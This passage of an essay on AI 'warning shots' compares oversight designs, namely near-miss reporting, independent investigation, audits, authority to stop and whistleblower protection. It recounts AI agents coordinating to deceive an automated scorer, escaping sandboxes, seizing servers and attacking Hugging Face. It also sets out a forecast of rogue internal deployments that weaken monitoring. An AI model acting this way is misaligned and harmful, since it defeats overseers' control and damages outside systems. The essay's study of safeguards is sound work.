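Yudkowsky and Soares don't rule out more alarming incidents, but they expect few people to find them conclusive. They point out that an AI system a tenth of the way to superintelligence doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet. They expect early escape attempts to be easy to explain away, because these will be rare or occur in artificial tests, and slightly more serious attempts to seem like old news.

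*If Anyone Builds It* also argues that a disaster large enough to shock everyone would probably come from a less capable system, and that people might draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, a company could conclude that bad users were the real danger and that it needed to build better AI quickly to defend against them.

Their main precedent for a warning that went unheeded is COVID-19. They take no position on whether the virus came from a laboratory, but they think even a small chance that it did should have been enough to stop research that makes viruses more dangerous. Such research was continuing with few restrictions when they wrote. The precedent is weaker than it looks because experts still disagree about the virus's origin, whereas OpenAI admitted within days that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

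Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators of that attack, wrote in a personal capacity that it was a clear and major warning shot, and that it might be the last. Six months earlier, a typical publicly known case of reward hacking was a single agent editing a test. Cotra had now seen hundreds of agents work together on a long project to deceive a scorer. She felt this was more than halfway from the earlier cases to a full AI takeover.

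There is no agreed scale for measuring such a distance, so "halfway" is an impression. She is more specific about what could come next. She thinks agents will probably be able to set up a lasting rogue deployment inside an AI company within about six months. They could then weaken the monitoring and recruit newer models, and would gain more control as the company handed over more of its work. By then, governments and armed forces might depend on the same systems. Her six-month forecast covers only whether agents will be able to set up the deployment, not whether they will do it.

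Cotra fears that there may be no other clear warning, because later groups of agents could hide better and companies could play down what they find. The July agents were trying to fool an automated scorer and made little effort to deceive human investigators. She and the MIRI authors therefore agree that the most dangerous systems may give no warning, but they disagree about whether a clear warning can come before those systems appear.

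The evidence since July favours Cotra on that question. OpenAI halted training and changed its monitoring, and more than a thousand AI workers signed a public letter. This was a stronger response than the "collective shrug" that Yudkowsky and Soares described in 2025. But OpenAI released a more capable model less than two months after the attack, so Yudkowsky and Soares may still be right that a warning doesn't produce a lasting change of course.

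How many warnings people get will depend partly on how quickly AI advances. Suppose there is a period in which agents are capable enough to do something alarming but not yet capable enough to hide it, and a clear incident occurs at random about once every two months. The chance of having no incident is about 0.2% if the period lasts a year and 37% if it lasts two months. If companies and governments learn from only one incident in four, even a year-long period has about a 22% chance of passing without a useful warning.

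Turner's model remains a sensible way to look for missed warnings as long as warnings continue and people can recognize them. It will stop being useful, just as the danger becomes greatest, if agents learn to hide their behaviour before it provides conclusive evidence of danger. Researchers could detect this change by measuring how long incidents go unnoticed. OpenAI took about a week to discover the attack on Hugging Face, while an attack by one of Anthropic's models went unnoticed in the company's files for about seven months.

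Known incidents would give a biased answer, because the best-hidden ones would be missing. A less biased method would extend the exercise in which a METR researcher played a misbehaving model inside Anthropic. Every few months, companies could have people plant the same set of disguised actions with help from the companies' newest model, and record how many the monitors and staff find and how quickly. If they found 90% within a day in one quarter and only 60% a year later, agents' ability to hide their actions would be improving faster than companies' ability to find them.

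## Institutions that would bring warnings to light sooner

OpenAI's agents left their notes in files that staff could have read at any time, so staff could have caught them in May or June without new technology. Someone needed to have a duty to pass the warning on, investigate it or stop the test. Other industries have tried five ways of creating such duties: near-miss reporting, independent investigation, outside audits, authority to stop work, and protection for people who object. These correct different failures, so a company could fully adopt one and still miss a warning that another would have caught.

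### Reporting near misses

In the autumn of 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, misunderstood an ambiguous clearance, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and flew into the mountain, killing all 92 people aboard.

Reporting systems are meant to get a warning from the organization that holds it to the one that needs it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, and NASA took over the reports a year later. Anyone in aviation can report a problem to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA's analysts remove the names, alert the FAA or the manufacturer to urgent hazards, and put many reports in a public database. In return, the FAA generally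 waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report within ten days.

People have sent in more than two million reports, but nobody knows how many accidents these prevented. American air travel became much safer over the same period, but cockpit instruments, radar and training also improved. The reports can't be used to estimate how common a fault is, because people choose whether to send them. They do show that people will report their own mistakes in large numbers when reporting protects them.

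The AI laws put the duty to report on companies rather than individuals, and they cover serious incidents rather than near misses. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares the deadlines. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives a company 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and 15 days to report other critical incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows two days if an incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Under the code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. China's guidelines sort AI security incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity.

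The main weakness of these rules is that they leave some incidents out. *Autonomous hacks show gap in US frontier AI risk response* (Whitford, 2026) identifies a gap in how American law handles serious incidents in training and testing that pose no imminent catastrophe. A message board built by agents falls into that gap. In aviation, a report of that kind would be welcome, but an engineer at an AI company has no neutral body to send it to and gets no protection for sending it. On 4 September, three state legislators, including the sponsors of the California and New York laws, asked AI companies to agree on a voluntary industry-wide safety pact (KTVU, *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*, 2026).

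### Independent investigation

After the TWA crash, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that pilots and controllers had misunderstood each other's responsibility for keeping an aircraft clear of high ground. The FAA clarified its rules and required large airliners to carry an instrument that warns pilots when they are flying towards the ground. Crashes of this kind became much rarer among American airliners.

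An investigation like this corrects misunderstandings of warnings that people have already noticed. An organization that misreads an event tends to fix the wrong thing, as OpenAI did when it treated the takeover of its Artifactory server as a software fault.

The NTSB can demand documents and take charge of the wreckage, but it can't fine anyone or write regulations. It publishes its findings. The law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages, so witnesses have less reason to be guarded. The board reports that recipients adopt more than four in five of its recommendations, which is a measure of its influence, not of lives saved. It also relies on engineers from the manufacturers and airlines under investigation, since few other people understand the aircraft as well.

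Barkett and colleagues consider the NTSB a useful model for AI. METR published a more detailed proposal a week after OpenAI admitted its role in the break-in. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to systematically log agents' misbehaviour and wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst cases. Investigators would first establish what the agent did, which safeguards were on and whether it would have gone further in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause, for example by checking whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour, and judge whether the company's planned remedy addressed it.

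An inquiry into a model's behaviour would require running the model again in similar situations, interviewing staff and searching the training data for earlier cases. The most thorough inquiry would include ablation, removing part of the training data to see whether the behaviour goes away. METR expects a full inquiry to take weeks or months and suggests publishing a narrower account of the basic facts sooner.

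Investigators need access to the model because a bad act can have several explanations. The post *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that an act alone can't show that a model is misaligned, and that researchers who look into alarming behaviour have mostly found benign causes. If the company lets them use the model, investigators can rerun it with one thing changed, which air accident investigators can't do with a crash. OpenAI had encrypted the main model before the outside investigators arrived.

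No American agency has the NTSB's powers over AI incidents. The nearest thing to a public inquiry is in the Senate. Josh Hawley, who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, sent OpenAI 16 questions about the attack and the company's response, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026). The subcommittee held a hearing on 30 September, where METR's president urged policymakers to rely on what people have observed AI systems do (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Another senator asked in a letter whether OpenAI restricted what METR and Redwood Research could see (reproduced by Capitol Releases, 2026). Senators and state attorneys general can compel answers, but they have no standing team that can rerun a model.

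Investigations are slow even when the investigator has every power it needs. The NTSB commonly takes a year or more to investigate a major accident, and in that time an AI company will have released several newer models.

### Outside audit

An auditor can look for problems before an accident happens. Audits work best on assumptions that everyone inside an organization shares and nobody checks, such as OpenAI's assumption that its sandboxes kept agents apart.

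*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) is the most developed proposal. Brundage leads an institute that promotes audits of this kind, so the paper is partly advocacy. Under the proposal, auditors would examine the whole company, including its training processes, its records of decisions and the models that only staff use, and would interview employees. Each finding would come with stated conditions and lapse when they no longer held, because a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days.

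Brundage and colleagues define four assurance levels, which indicate how far outsiders can rely on an audit. At the lowest, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company gives them and mostly assess a particular system. The second level, their near-term goal for the leading companies, requires more private information, less reliance on the company's own statements and an assessment of the whole organization. The top two levels aren't yet feasible. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

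Financial auditing shows what can go wrong. American companies choose and pay their own auditors. After the Enron scandal, Congress created a board to inspect the auditors' work. In 2023 its inspectors found that in 46% of the audits they reviewed, the auditors had gathered too little evidence to support their opinion. The inspectors pick risky audits, so the overall rate is probably lower.

The best measurement comes from a field experiment in Gujarat, India, which Esther Duflo and three other economists published in 2013. Industrial plants had been choosing and paying the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported readings just under the legal limit when the true ones were higher. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80%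 less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants they audited then polluted less.

For AI, the largest commitment is the White House Accord of 29 September, signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX). Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan focused on independent audits and internal controls, and concludes that the United States is keeping to self-regulation. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, from the center that publishes Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), also calls the commitments voluntary.

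In December the six companies agreed that by 31 December each would have an internal team and an outside auditor monitoring the safety of its models. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that a company that misses the deadline faces no penalty. Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The companies are therefore choosing auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors will check, and an auditor who doesn't expect to check much may be the easiest to hire. The companies are also choosing their own auditors, as firms in Gujarat did before the experiment.

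A voluntary promise can still gain some legal force. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, point out that American courts judge negligence by what is reasonable, which may be stricter than common practice. In 1932, a court held a tugboat owner at fault for not having a working radio on board, even though most tugs had none. If outside audits become standard advice, a company that skipped them might have trouble defending itself in court after an accident.

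### Authority to stop

Reporting, investigation and audit produce information, but they do little when staff have that information and carry on anyway, as OpenAI's on-call staff did on 27 June. Barkett and colleagues propose a safety organization that reports outside the chain of managers responsible for releases. It could delay or halt a release, and managers under pressure to ship could not override it.

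The burden of proof matters as much as the power to stop a test. Suppose pausing an evaluation costs $500,000 and an escape would cost $100 million. A pause is then worthwhile whenever the chance of an escape is above 0.5%. Staff who must show that an escape is likely before they stop will let the test run even at 20%. Requiring them to stop unless they can show that the alarm is false brings their decisions much closer to the 0.5% threshold.

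Evidence from other fields is mostly anecdotal and not encouraging. Workers on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had authority to stop any job they thought unsafe, but nobody used it in time to prevent the blowout that killed eleven of them in 2010. NASA gave its engineers and safety staff a more independent voice after losing the shuttle Columbia in 2003. In 2006 its chief engineer and its head of safety both declared the shuttle Discovery not ready to fly, because foam could break off the fuel tank, as it had on Columbia's last flight. Their votes could not block the launch, and NASA's administrator overruled them. Discovery came back safely, which could easily have made the next objection harder to win.

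OpenAI has gone further than most companies are known to have. Besides the rule that staff should pause a test if they can't dismiss a severe alert within 30 minutes, OpenAI promises in its technical report to specify which behaviours staff must escalate, including attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorized coordination between agents in separate runs. It also promises to settle who can pause work, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart. The company is working on a mechanism that would end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers the alert.

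The people with these powers still work for OpenAI, whose leaders can reject the advice of its safety staff. The 30-minute rule covers alerts during training and testing, when a pause causes relatively little disruption, but not the decision to release a model. OpenAI could show how much this authority matters in practice by publishing how often staff paused something, how often the alarm was false and how often a manager reversed the decision.

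### Protection for dissent

Turner's cases include many people who knew about a danger and could not get anyone to listen. Barkett and colleagues want AI companies to record safety objections formally, answer them in writing and escalate them through people who aren't under pressure to release. An executive who has to sign a written answer may think harder about the objection, and the answer will be on record if the objector turns out to be right.

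Whistleblower laws protect people who escalate a warning. The most informative measurements of whistleblowing come from corporate fraud. A 2010 study of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies, by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, found that employees brought 17% of them to light and auditors 10%. In health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Most of the employees whose names became public said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed.

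Rewards therefore seem to help, and legal protection alone does not make speaking out safe. Fraud is easier to expose than a poorly understood hazard, because most people agree that fraud is wrong once they see the evidence.

SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. They can report to the state's attorney general or a federal authority if they have good reason to believe their company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. This is close to the system of written answers that Barkett and colleagues want.

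But the law's coverage is narrow. A software engineer who notices something odd may not count as responsible for risk, and an employee who thinks a test needs better monitoring may not be able to show a danger of catastrophe. The employees who said executives had pressed them to keep quiet about the German wiki might not have qualified on either ground. The law also can't make a manager agree with an objection.

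### The designs against the events at OpenAI

The table applies each design to the months before the break-in, ordered by the earliest date each could have made a difference. The likelihoods are judgments.

| Design | Earliest useful date | Chance of preventing the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Written answers to objections | Before May, when two employees emailed executives about monitoring | Possible, less than even |
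| Audit of the whole company | Before May | Possible, less than even |
| Near-miss reports inside the company | 26 May, with most of the effect on 27 June or 5 July | About even |
| Authority to stop, and to refuse a restart | 27 June | Better than even |
| Independent investigation | 5 July | Small, unless testing had to wait for it |
| Reporting laws as they stand | None | None |

The alert on 27 June was real and staff had traced it correctly, so they could not have established that it was a false alarm. Under OpenAI's present rule, they would have been expected to pause. OpenAI's chronology shows that a pause would have come a day after the agents took control of the server and two days before the agents first ran their own code on it.

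A pause alone would not have been enough, since the agents later escaped through a different flaw. The decision to restart on 7 July mattered more. The day before, staff had brought a rebuilt server online, and three early attempts to reach outside addresses through it had failed, which could have looked like proof that the repair worked. An independent person who had to be convinced that the agents could not get out might have asked why anything was still trying to reach those addresses, and might have insisted on turning on the monitors that OpenAI was not using for these tests.

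A near-miss report from the team that saw the message board in late May would probably not have halted anything by itself, but it would have been useful a month later if somebody had matched it with the alert of 27 June. With a report about the wiki as well, that person would have had three cases of agents taking over shared systems. Such reports would have made the authority to stop much more effective, because the people deciding on the restart would have known that agents had done this repeatedly.

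The two employees who wrote to executives were told that the tests had to go ahead. The answer might have been different if a rule had required it to be written and copied to the board's safety committee, especially since OpenAI could afford the monitoring, which it later adopted. But executives who believed the release date came first could have said so in writing and carried on.

METR had examined OpenAI's arrangements in February and March, and the break-in still happened, which counts against audits. But auditors can find holes in monitoring when that is their task. In October, a METR employee and a Redwood employee spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's list of updates. An auditor who had simply asked in April for a list of tests running without monitors would probably have learned of many.

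An investigation that began when the damaged server was discovered on 5 July would have had six days before the attack on Hugging Face started, less time than the outside investigators later spent waiting for data. An inquiry into an earlier escape would have had more time. Anthropic disclosed in April that Claude Mythos Preview had broken out of a test environment, and a prompt public finding about how it did so might have led OpenAI to test its own sandboxes differently.

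The reporting laws would have added nothing, because OpenAI announced its role the day after discovering it. Most of the deadlines would have allowed more time, even if they had applied.

This exercise benefits from hindsight. If the same rule had also stopped fifty harmless evaluations between May and July, managers might have abandoned it before 27 June.

### Floods of reports, and other objections

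The Frontier Model Forum worries about a flood of reports. Mengesha, in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, adds that false alarms make a warning system less credible and create pressure to relax its standards, and that a system without steady funding declines into periodic check-ins. But even if a company's staff filed 5,000 near misses a year, an analyst spending ten minutes on each could read them all in about 830 hours, less than half a working year. Recognizing the few that matter is harder, though a larger collection helps in one respect, because an analyst can see which oddities recur.

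Auditors' dependence on the companies they audit is a more serious problem. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, that people wait before moving between auditor and company, and that a separate body hold auditors to account. The Gujarat experiment suggests going further by taking the choice of auditor away from the company. Auditors can also depend on a company for access. Redwood Research notes that the investigators of the Hugging Face attack took no payment from OpenAI, in line with standard policy, and METR had recently raised commitments of about $71 million. The investigators still needed OpenAI's permission to enter the building. If auditors had a legal right of access, they would not have to worry about being invited back.

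Some disclosures would help attackers. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, wants the law to make companies publish records of what their agents did and what engineers had asked them to do, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. The records from July would include working methods for breaking into servers. A company can give the full record to a government body or an auditor at once and publish it after the makers of the affected software fix the flaws. But every organization that holds the record becomes another target. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys and later probed its public systems, though it believes they got nothing sensitive.

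The objection that compliance turns into ritual is the hardest to answer, because Barkett and colleagues argue that organizations drift while following their procedures. Kierans and colleagues describe research that found formal compliance in Japan's nuclear industry allowed "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. More forms would not have helped there, but it might help to test the institution itself, for example by planting a fake near-miss report each month and recording how long it takes to reach somebody who can act.

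Mengesha's proposal is another way to make ritual easier to detect. Companies would file plans with a public authority stating how they would respond to a particular event, and could forfeit a bond if it happened and they didn't act. OpenAI, for example, might have promised to halt all tests if agents in separate sandboxes communicated. The responders on 27 June would then have had to decide whether to break that promise, as well as whether an alert looked serious.

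Finally, many rules apply to models that companies release but not to those they keep for internal use. The Next Web explains that European duties to report serious incidents begin once a model is on the market, whereas the model behind most of the July attack was never meant for release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part, was a commercial product, so the rules might have covered some of the incident. Outside testing has had the same limitation. METR published the summary of its pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, the day that agents in OpenAI's research systems took control of the Artifactory server.

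Lawmakers could correct this by making duties depend on a model's abilities or on the company developing it. SB 53 already does this to a small extent by requiring large developers to regularly send the state summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from using their models internally. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) argues that, for risks from misalignment, periodically assessing a whole company is much more promising than reviewing one model at its release. An assessment every six months would still have missed the ten weeks between the first note on the message board and the alert that exposed the agents, unless the auditors also had some continuous access.

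### Which designs have the best evidence

Outside audits have the strongest evidence, but only in the form tested in Gujarat, in which the audited company neither chose nor paid the auditor. A randomized experiment found that this changed both what auditors reported and what plants did. There is little evidence on whether the result carries over to AI. Auditors can measure smoke from a chimney against a legal limit, but nobody has a comparable instrument for whether a model will try to escape.

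Independent investigation comes second. There is no randomized evidence for it, but in many aviation cases investigators found the cause of an accident, regulators or manufacturers fixed it, and that kind of accident became rarer. Investigation depends on identifying a cause precisely enough to fix it, which researchers have only begun to do for AI models.

Protection for dissent ranks third because the fraud study is observational, and employees may report more in health care for reasons other than the rewards. Near-miss reporting is fourth. It has produced an enormous number of reports, but there is no good estimate of how many accidents they prevented. Authority to stop comes last because its record consists of a few episodes, and in some of them people had the authority but did not use it or lost the argument.

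This order is nearly the reverse of the one the OpenAI case suggests, where authority to stop would probably have helped most and an investigation very little. One case chosen because it went wrong shouldn't outweigh decades of experience in other industries. But a company can quickly and easily give its safety staff the power to refuse a restart, and can withdraw that power if they use it too often. Assigned auditors and an AI version of the NTSB would probably need legislation.

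The accord could supply better evidence if the six companies allowed it. Randomly assigning independent auditors to three companies and letting the other three choose their own would provide little evidence, because with only 20 possible assignments, even a perfect result would occur by chance one time in 20. It would be more informative to plant 30 gaps for each auditor to find, such as tests running without monitors. The companies would soon learn whether auditors they had chosen themselves found fewer gaps than the independent ones. Simulated alerts could similarly test authority to stop, if half the responders had to justify stopping and the other half had to justify carrying on.
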